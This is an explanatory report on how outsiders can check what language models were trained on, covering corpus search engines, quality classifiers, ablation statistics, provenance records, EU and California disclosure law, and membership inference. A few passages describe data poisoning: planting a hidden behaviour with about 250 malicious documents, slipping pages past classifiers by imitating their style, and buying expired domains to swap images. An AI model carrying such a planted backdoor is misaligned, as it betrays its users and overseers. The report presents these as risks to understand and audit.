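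The SoftMatcha 2 index for FineWeb-Edu's 1.4 trillion tokens (6.7 terabytes) is 21.6 terabytes, including the text, and took 53.8 hours to build. The infini-gram index for the same corpus is 9.9 terabytes without the text and took 61.2 hours. In a search for 2,564 questions from public tests, exact matching flagged 338. SoftMatcha 2 flagged another 36, and the researchers confirmed 29 of those by hand. The gain is modest, partly because SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" or find a test question that has been completely reworded.

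Another option is an ordinary full-text search engine such as Elasticsearch, which Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used for the Apertus index. It ignores capitals and accents and can allow a set number of extra words between the search terms, so a search for "climate change" can also find "climate action and change". Their indexes were 1.1 to 2.8 times the size of the data, and the whole project used less than 0.1% of the computing used to train Apertus.

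Hits from this kind of search need careful reading. Three words from a list of French obscenities, "con", "péter" and "bitte", together had 190 million hits. "Con" is also Spanish and Italian for "with", and "bitte" is German for "please", so many of the hits are probably harmless text in other languages. Almost 3 million English documents contained at least one of the team's chemical-weapons terms, but the most common were substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, which have many ordinary uses.

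Ruckdeschel and colleagues built InfiniSearch, a tool that searches by subject instead of by wording. A language model suggests synonyms and related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for vicarious trauma. The program looks up combinations of these terms in an infini-gram index, and smaller models rank the results. The team also broke part of OLMo 2's answer about trauma into eleven claims, searched for each, and ranked the documents they found together with OLMoTrace's. The best OLMoTrace document ranked about 85th on average, but the test covered only one answer.

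InfiniSearch is much less useful for showing that a corpus contains nothing on a subject. In a test collection where the relevant documents were known, the original keywords matched 69.6% of them, and the added terms raised this to 85.0%. For the hardest tenth of questions, the figure was only 45%. Reaching these figures would mean retrieving every match, nearly 4 million documents per question. The top 1,000 results, a more practical number to retrieve, contained 39% of the relevant documents.

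When a search has incomplete recall, researchers can be wrong to conclude that the corpus lacks whatever the search didn't find. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) sorts questions by whether a model's training data contain the answer. It searches by keyword first, then by similarity of meaning if a language model classifies the keyword hits as irrelevant. A question counts as unanswerable until the search finds a document with the answer, so missing such a document can produce a wrong label.

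### What a hit and a miss prove

A hit in an exact search proves that the string is in the indexed files, but the string may not be the item the searcher was looking for. Xu and colleagues found the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" on a page of miscellaneous sentences that had nothing to do with the test. Such coincidences become less likely as the matching string gets longer.

Failing to find a short string in a corpus proves more than failing to find a long one. If a corpus doesn't contain a short phrase, it can't contain any longer text that includes the phrase word for word. The absence of a whole page rules out only exact copies of that page. Someone who wants to show that a novel is absent should therefore search for many short, distinctive fragments of it. Xu and colleagues did this with test questions, cutting each into overlapping 50-character pieces and measuring what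 share of the pieces occurred in the corpus. If the corpus held a copy with one changed word, the pieces without that word would still match, but a translation would probably match none of them.

A search that finds nothing proves only that one string is absent from one version of the corpus, under one tokenisation. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, the engine converts a query to tokens and finds only matches that line up with token boundaries, so a search for "a" counts the word rather than the letter. Ruckdeschel and colleagues point out that a word directly after a quotation mark can be a different token from the same word after a space, so a search for one misses the other. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page, that engine searches by character, which avoids this problem, but the search is case-sensitive.

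The version matters because extraction programs differ. Xu and colleagues used Resiliparse for the Common Crawl pages in their index. A sentence that Resiliparse drops would be missing from the index, but could still be in the corpus of a developer who used another program.

A count of zero can come from an incomplete search. The search engine infini-gram can count places where two phrases occur near each other, by default within 100 tokens. If either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine checks a random subset and estimates the total. The documentation gives "birds AND oil" as a search that may return zero for this reason. The engine marks such counts as approximate, but that label is lost when someone copies only the number.

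### Who can search

Only someone who holds a corpus can index it, so everyone else depends on what holders release. Through infini-gram, the public can search the full training data of three OLMo models and several other open corpora. infini-gram mini adds seven Common Crawl crawls from 2025. Most leading developers publish neither their training data nor an index of it.

Researchers without access to the real corpus sometimes build a substitute. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) indexed about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources as a "proxy for presence in pretraining data". Finding a text in such an index shows that a developer could have collected it, but failing to find it shows very little, since Apertus alone was trained on 25 times as many tokens.

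A developer could search its own corpus and publish the results, or let outsiders submit queries. Either way, outsiders would have to trust that the indexed files were the ones used in training, because no search can prove that. Ruckdeschel and colleagues warn that a public search interface could expose even non-commercial projects to legal action, which gives developers a reason not to offer one.

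## How can anyone show that training data are good?

Inspection alone can't show that training data are good, because that depends on what they are for, and even a stated purpose can be too vague to settle which data are better. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares models trained on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-baseline. FineWeb-Edu gave better scores on MMLU and the science benchmarks ARC and OpenBookQA, while DCLM-baseline gave better scores on the common-sense benchmarks HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. But *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) cites 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, where DCLM scored higher on MMLU, at 53.4% to 42.9%. Model size or how the questions were asked may explain the reversal. The same paper also let a trained model look up passages in each corpus while it answered MMLU questions, and the two corpora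 were about equally useful, at 74.5% for DCLM and 75.2% for FineWeb-Edu.

Developers rely on three kinds of evidence: surface features of the text, scores from a quality classifier, and ablation runs, in which they train small models on different corpora and compare the results.

### Surface rules and duplicates

Surface rules take little compute to apply and are easy for others to check. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) derived theirs by comparing a better and a worse version of one crawl. They computed more than 50 statistics on both, such as average line length, and looked for values that were more common in the worse version. This gave 16 candidate rules. They trained models on text filtered by each rule and kept the best three. One discards documents in which at most 12% of the lines end with punctuation, and the other two target repeated lines and very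 short lines. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Such rules catch menus and keyword lists, but they would not remove a fluent page of false medical advice.

A low duplicate rate can accompany worse training data. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 of their crawls, checking each older crawl against the newer ones, which deleted up to 90% of the oldest crawls. For one crawl from 2013, a model trained on 171 billion tokens of the deleted text was better than one trained on the 31 billion tokens that remained. The remaining text had more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because pages worth keeping online had appeared again in later crawls and so been deleted from this one. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately worked better, even though it left five times as much text.

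### What a quality classifier measures

A quality classifier learns from examples. To build DCLM-baseline, Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) trained a simple classifier to distinguish about 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 random web documents. The good examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The researchers then kept the 10% of documents that the classifier scored highest.

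The FineWeb team used Meta's Llama 3 to grade the educational value of 460,000 pages on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these grades and kept the pages that it scored 3 or higher, which became FineWeb-Edu. On the other 50,000 pages, the smaller model's decisions about which pages to keep had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 82%. Because Llama's grades were used as the correct answers, this score measures agreement with Llama rather than educational value.

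A classifier of the DCLM type doesn't simply measure how much a document resembles the good examples. If it were perfect, its score for a document would be

score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

where p(good) is the document's probability among the good examples and p(web) its probability among ordinary web pages. A document that is four times as likely among the good examples scores 0.8. One that is equally likely in both scores 0.5, even if it is a very typical good example. A high score therefore also requires being unlike the rest of the web.

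In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this implication by training 350-million-parameter models on increasingly selective subsets of a web corpus. Scores on ARC-Easy, the easier half of ARC, generally rose. But for every set of good examples except ARC-Easy itself, the models eventually got worse at predicting those examples. They also propose, as a stricter test of quality, that a model trained on clean text should predict messy text better than a model trained on the messy text does. This held for text they had dirtied on purpose but not for subsets chosen by a quality classifier, which suggests that the classifier's scores mostly reflect style or subject.

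The choice of good examples makes a large difference. Li and colleagues scored models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they were instructions and Reddit posts. They also found that human judgements of quality were little help in choosing good training data.

Style alone can change a classifier's decision. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu classifier score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they checked. Across three classifiers, between 5% and 7% of the rewritten documents passed a threshold of 3 after originally scoring 2 or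 less. Some of the rise may be justified if the rewriting also removed clutter. Human annotators graded 100 documents 0.77 points lower on average than Llama did, but these documents' scores had changed the most after rewriting, so the gap for typical pages could be smaller.

### Whose text scores low

Quality filters also change which subjects and people a corpus represents. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu had more pages on education and history than FineWeb, and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting tweets in African American English. It was also worse on Reddit and 4chan, so part of the effect may be a general preference for formal over informal writing.

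*Data Caricatures* (2025) also reports that open corpora often underrepresent African American Language, and that the banned-word list used to build C4 removes a disproportionate amount of it. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, summarises earlier findings that quality filters favour writing typical of wealthier and more educated groups, and that the filters' scores don't match other standards of quality, such as truthfulness or winning a Pulitzer Prize. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that building any corpus requires some view of what good language is, and that the appropriate view depends on the goals of the work.

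For languages with less text online, a strict filter may leave too little to train on. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes test runs of 103 billion tokens that used each token at most twice, except in Arabic, where keeping only the top 10% of documents meant repeating the text ten times.

### Training small models to compare corpora

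An ablation run directly measures how a corpus affects a model. The developer trains models that differ only in their data and gives them the same tests. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on each version of their data and averaged the scores. In a longer comparison, using 350 billion tokens, switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%.

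Li and colleagues turned this into a public competition. Entrants select data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, and models trained on each selection with a fixed recipe are compared on 53 tests. In the team's own comparison of filtering methods, models trained on pages chosen by a classifier scored 30.2, against 27.5 for text filtered only by surface rules and 26.1 for the pages with the most prominent links. Two other methods scored 29.2 and 29.0, but their order is uncertain because the team could not sufficiently study variation between runs. Leaked test questions can also inflate scores, but scores didn't fall when the team removed the MMLU and HellaSwag questions it could detect from the training data and retrained.

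Small runs are useful only if the corpus that wins at small scale also wins at large scale. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three runs for each combination. The ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs of corpora. About 60 of the 300 pairs were therefore wrong, compared with 150 expected from random guessing. The errors are probably concentrated among corpora that are close in quality. If so, each error does little harm, but close comparisons are also where a developer most needs a test. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better with the same amount of computing.

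Reliability varied greatly between tests. Very small models were enough to rank corpora on ARC Easy, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were clearly better than chance only when they came from partly trained models of the full target size. On two coding tests, the accuracy of the rankings rose from near chance to about 80% when the team scored small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer. On two mathematics tests, this worked only if the team scored the large models in the same way, but a model can give the right answer a higher probability without being able to produce it.

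The ranking can also depend on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-baseline with a more strictly deduplicated version. DCLM-baseline did better at one common learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. The paper argues that each corpus should be judged at its own best settings, since developers tune the settings before a large run. Across 23 datasets, rankings from small models trained at standard rates correlated below 0.75 with rankings from larger, tuned models. When the small models were trained at much lower rates, the correlation was above 0.92. The largest models in this study, like those in *DataDecide*, had about a billion parameters, so neither study shows how well such rankings hold for models hundreds of times larger.

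### How many runs are enough?

Two training runs on the same corpus give different scores because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random, with both fixed by a number called a seed. In *DataDecide*, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora. Scores also vary within a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, the harder half of ARC, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions.

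Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that one corpus is really 0.6 points better than another. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test that wrongly finds one 5% of the time. The number of runs needed for each corpus is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.6² ≈ 10.9

or about 11. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The table shows what fewer runs would achieve.

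| Runs per corpus | Chance that the better corpus scores higher | Chance that the difference is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 14% |
| 2 | 88% | 22% |
| 3 | 93% | 31% |
| 5 | 97% | 47% |
| 11 | 99.8% | 80% |

These figures assume that the developer already knows the standard deviation. Estimating it from the same runs raises the number of runs needed on each corpus to about 12. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the number would be about 175. Li and colleagues estimate that a run takes 240 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,700 hours with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Eleven runs on each of two corpora would therefore take 5,280 hours at the smaller size and 81,400 at the larger. The larger total is about what Penedo and colleagues used for all their FineWeb experiments.

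Larger differences need far fewer runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages, with five seeds each. The averages were 15.4 and 14.2 points, with standard deviations under 0.4, and the worst run of the better method beat the best run of the other. This is convincing only for models of 400 million parameters, because the team ran single seeds at larger sizes. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports three seeds per corpus, with standard deviations of up to 0.66 points. Many comparisons still use only one seed. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) gives single-run averages of 0.3962 and 0.3961 for two of its data mixtures, which give no reason to prefer either.

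Testing many options makes a lucky result more likely. If a team tried 16 useless filters with two runs each, and the same noise of 0.5 points, the best one would appear to raise the score by about 0.6 points on average. Penedo and colleagues chose their rules from 16 candidates, but they confirmed the gain with longer runs.

### What benchmark scores leave out

A corpus can do best in every small-scale comparison and still be the wrong choice for a large model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, both unfiltered and after applying each of five filters. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions. Among models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, those trained on the unfiltered text made the best predictions on three reference corpora. The strictest filter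 left only about 14 million tokens, so models trained on them reread the same text many times, while models trained on the unfiltered text kept learning new things from it. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped.

They estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data would beat training on data filtered by a standard set of rules at about 10³⁰ operations, which by their figures is some 2,000 times the computing used in the largest current training runs. The largest pool they tested had 10 billion tokens, so this is a very long extrapolation. They also expect false statements to do harm at any scale, because a model trained on many statements that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that it is. In four subjects they checked, documents supporting the correct answers to MMLU questions outnumbered those contradicting them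 by at least ten to one, but this ratio may not hold for subjects where misinformation is common.

Other properties change with model size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) measures how well models' confidence tracks their performance on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. At 240 million parameters, the correlation was 0.68 for a model trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus filtered by surface rules, and −0.12 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. At 1 billion, the correlation was slightly higher for FineWeb-Edu, but only because the correlation for RefinedWeb was much lower than at 240 million.

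Ablation runs are nearly useless for finding rare harmful content. Suppose FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens included 250 malicious documents, the number that Souly, Rando and colleagues found was enough to plant a hidden behaviour. A run on a random 28 billion of those tokens would probably include none of them, and even if it included some, ordinary benchmarks wouldn't test for the behaviour. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that attackers could also get their pages past a classifier by imitating the style it scores highly.

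Benchmarks can also test for the same qualities that the filter selects. Llama was told to look for school-level knowledge when grading FineWeb pages, and FineWeb-Edu's largest reported gain was on ARC, which consists of school science questions. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, the filter that raised ARC-Easy scores most was the one that used ARC-Easy as its examples of good data. Neither result is much evidence of how well the data would train a model to write dialogue or understand slang. Li and colleagues used a broader set of 53 tests, but they list fairness, safety and languages other than English among the areas that still need work.

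## What do provenance records and public disclosures establish?

Claims about where a text came from depend mostly on provenance records, which are only statements by whoever wrote them. A record may be wrong from the start, and it can become separated from the dataset as people copy, merge and filter the data.

### Documents that travel with a dataset

The datasheet is the best-known kind of record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) modeled it on the sheet of technical details that electronics manufacturers supply with each component. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses it is suited to and who maintains it. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson of Google, 2022) proposed a related format, with layers of increasing detail for different readers.

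Datasheets and data cards are written for people to read, but programs can read parts of some other formats. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a structured file that gives a dataset's name, licence, creators and file layout. It can also hold a checksum for each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard for listing the components of software, gained a dataset profile in version 3.0, also in 2024. The profile's field for sensitive personal information accepts "yes", "no" or "noAssertion", so a valid record can give no information on this point.

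A matching checksum shows that a file is the one its makers described. The description could still be false, and the checksum is no evidence that anyone trained a model on the file. Tying a record to a particular training run requires more, such as digital signatures or evidence from the hardware.

### How often licence records are wrong

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), a study by Longpre, Mahari and other AI researchers and lawyers, tested how reliable licence records are. The team traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly used for fine-tuning models, back to their makers and compared the makers' chosen licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and the error rate was above 50%. The listed licence was often more permissive than the real one, so a developer who relied on it could end up with data that the makers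 had reserved for non-commercial use.

The audit covered well-known datasets with identifiable makers, so it can't show whether the rates are worse for obscure datasets, though they may be. Most web pages have no licence record.

Even a correct licence grants only the rights that the dataset's makers held. Someone who compiles film subtitles can license the compilation, but not the films' dialogue. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video* (2024), a later audit by the same group, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. It found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used text, speech and video datasets came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. A metadata file's licence field normally gives the dataset's own terms, so a developer who relied on it would miss most of those restrictions.

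### Permission that changes over time

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 web domains that supplied text for three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined the largest sources in each corpus with 10,000 domains drawn at random. The researchers used archived copies of the sites to track how their rules had changed since 2016.

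In about a year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt rules put roughly 5% of C4's tokens off limits to AI crawlers, including 28% of those from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which crawlers don't read, restricted 45% of C4. A statement that a corpus "respects robots.txt" therefore needs a date. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, so a developer who downloads it today gets many pages whose owners have since refused permission.

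The file also gives the wishes of whoever runs the site, who may not have written its content. If a reader pastes a newspaper article into a forum, a crawler that obeys the forum's rules can collect the article even if the newspaper forbids it.

### Why records of web data decay

The record of where a web document came from is usually a URL and a date. Checking it later means visiting the URL, but the page may be gone. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2024) tested a sample of pages that Common Crawl had saved over a decade and found that 38% of those from 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023. Common Crawl keeps the text it saved, so the training data survive, but once the live page is gone, nobody can use it to check who published the text or on what terms.

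A web address can also pass to a new owner. This matters most for image datasets such as LAION-5B, which consist of links from which each user downloads the images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. If the attacker replaced those images, the list of links would stay the same. Checksums of the original images would reveal the change, but they would also reject an image that a site had merely resized.

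Copied text can make provenance records misleading. A deduplication program keeps one copy of each text but can't determine which came first, so a news article may be recorded under the address of a site that copied it without permission. A publisher who searched the corpus's metadata for its own domain would then miss the article, even though the corpus contained it. Keeping the addresses of the deleted copies as well would let the publisher find it, but this makes the record larger and still doesn't identify the original.

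### What Europe requires

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rule took effect. The summary must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. The required detail depends on where the data came from.

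| Source | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each one above 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and of what type | Who the rightsholders are |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
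| The provider's own crawling | Crawler names, behaviour and dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it was used, and which services it came from | How much there was |
| Synthetic data | Names of the generating models that are on the market, and some information about others | How much text each model wrote |

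The provider reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the middle range, as would a corpus a thousandth of its size. The provider doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, so a summary can't support a claim about proportions, such as how much of the corpus is synthetic.

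The domain list is the most specific item on the form, but it covers only the developer's own crawling. Pages taken from Common Crawl count as a public dataset, so their domains don't have to be listed. That would exempt about three-quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Outsiders could look up the domains in Common Crawl's archives if they knew which crawls the developer had used, but they still couldn't tell which pages had survived filtering.

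The list probably covers most of the text the developer crawled itself, since large sites supply far more than small ones. It's much less useful to the owner of a small site, because a company that crawled a million domains would list only 100,000. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that companies answer rightsholders' questions about the other 900,000. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

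Under the synthetic-data entry, a provider would have to name a model like OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which rewrote Reddit discussions for Olmo 3. But the form excludes models used only to clean or enrich data, which would seem to include Llama 3's grading of web pages for FineWeb-Edu. A provider can therefore leave out a model even if it was used to decide what stays in a whole corpus.

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and demand changes, and non-compliance can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission, the office will not check "whether specific content has been used or not". A lawsuit, a leak or tests on the model would therefore be more likely to reveal that a provider had omitted a source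 than the office's ordinary supervision would.

### How good are the summaries?

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a way to grade these summaries. The method splits the form into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. An evaluator marks each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second person checks the marks. The questions have different weights, which range from 1 to 25 according to *Methodology*, a guide from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the project. The weighted marks produce one percentage for transparency (how fully and clearly the provider gives the information) and another for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

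In January 2026 the team found only four summaries. They also graded a similar document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form. They don't show that the answers are true, because evaluators assume an answer is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. They also don't measure how much an outsider learns about the data. For example, Bria AI, which makes image generators, reported using only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data. Sections that don't apply don't lower a score, so Bria's summary earned an A for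 usefulness even though it didn't have to name any rightsholders.

A low grade doesn't prove a legal breach either, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers who volunteered more. They chose the weights themselves, and say that providers and rightsholders haven't yet tested the method. The second evaluator saw the first one's marks, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that independent graders would agree.

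The specific omissions are stronger evidence than the grades. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires a list. Most providers said they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but didn't give the version. Some wording left it unclear whether the provider had done anything. For example, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, so a rightsholder can't tell whether it filtered the data for a particular model.

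By 2 December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64, and 46 models that the lab believed should have a summary but didn't. The numbers of found and missing summaries have both more than doubled since August, so the rise in missing summaries mostly reflects a longer list of models. Found summaries made up 66% of the total in August and 63% in December.

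Those percentages are rough, because one summary can legally cover several models. For example, the lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol were a modified version of Luna with no important differences, OpenAI might not have to publish a separate one. The lab counts Sol's summary as missing and describes its list as preliminary.

Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 received a D+ or lower for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the best grades went to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus. This is some evidence that the form can be filled in well, although developers that already publish their corpus have little left to keep secret.

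### What California requires

California's law, known as AB 2013, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Before making such a system available to Californians, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets. The twelve required topics, listed in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
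- the number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for the number
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned the data, and why
- when the data were collected and first used, and whether the developer used synthetic data

Systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are military systems available only to federal agencies.

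Almost any corpus scraped from the web contains copyrighted text and personal information, so answering "yes" to those questions reveals little. The law also doesn't expressly require a list of domains or the names of the models that wrote synthetic data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as grouping the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. An illustrator could learn from this that OpenAI uses public material, but not whether it used a particular drawing.

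It is unclear how much detail the law requires. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that legislators replaced an earlier requirement for a "description of each dataset" with the looser wording, partly because a developer's choice of datasets might be a secret. The firm argues that a single summary of all the datasets could still defeat the law's purpose, for instance if a developer listed some sources without showing which dataset came from which source. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the statute has no enforcement provision, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

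### The challenge from xAI

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a limited disclosure the next day. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the state from enforcing the law against xAI during the case.

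xAI's trade-secret claim failed at this stage because the company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). It had argued in general terms that differences between developers' datasets matter competitively. The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets.

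On free speech, the judge held that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. States have more freedom to regulate such speech, but under the test he applied, California still has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that this question was close. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but he also wrote that further litigation might show that high-level summaries are of limited use. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which falls short of the likelihood that an injunction requires. He rejected the vagueness argument for now, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty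 throughout its complaint.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, Popular AI reports, the court had not published a decision. Developers must still comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional questions open. A broad ruling for xAI could reach much further, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear for other transparency laws, including future ones.

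### Would disclosure give away trade secrets?

xAI's argument is that choosing datasets and deciding how to use them takes costly research, and that the results are valuable only while competitors don't know them. In its reply brief on appeal, it said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for some details. A competitor who could copy another company's data mix, for instance, would save the cost of trial runs like those behind Olmo 3's.

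The main reply to the trade secrets objection is that the law doesn't require developers to disclose such details. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a developer with a new rule of thumb for filtering data, which could state that it filters its data without revealing the rule. The developer could also keep secret how it divides datasets between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries for California, and Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for information that general to qualify as a trade secret.

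He also argues that the public has an interest in the information, because collection dates can show where a model's knowledge is likely to be out of date, and sources can help outsiders judge the risk that somebody has planted malicious documents or that test questions have leaked into the data. A group of AI researchers makes a similar argument in a brief to the appeals court. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes them as warning that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination.

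A summary general enough to give nothing away to competitors is too general for most purposes of disclosure. Collection dates are useful even in a short summary, but finding leaked test questions requires the text itself, and a few hundred malicious documents could go unnoticed in almost any source listed as "public internet data". The European form is a compromise under which developers name large public datasets but can keep the data mix secret. The AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had supplied the list of domains, which is the most useful item for outsiders.

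Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators, rather than to everyone, might meet some of the public's needs. It could protect trade secrets while allowing far more detail. A regulator with access to the corpus could search it for particular works or test questions, but this would go well beyond the AI Office's current role of supervising the summaries.

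## Can a trained model reveal whether it saw a particular document?

Someone who can't search a corpus can still test a model trained on it. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so a document from the corpus (a member) should have a slightly higher log-likelihood than a similar document from outside it (a non-member). Membership inference tests for that difference. Researchers call these methods attacks because they first studied them as a threat to privacy.

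### Five scores

Most attacks reduce a document to one number and classify the document as training data if that number is above a cut-off. For example, a model might give the five tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.02, 0.4 and 0.9, whose natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22, −3.91, −0.92 and −0.11.

| Score | Calculation | Value for this text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average log-probability per token | −1.17 |
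| Zlib | Total log-probability divided by compressed size in bytes | −0.23, if it compresses to 25 bytes |
| Min-K% | Average of the lowest K% of log-probabilities | −3.91, with K = 20 |
| Min-K%++ | Average of the lowest K% after adjusting each for its position | −3.0 or so, as explained below |
| Reference ratio | Average log-probability minus the same average under a reference model | +0.14, as explained below |

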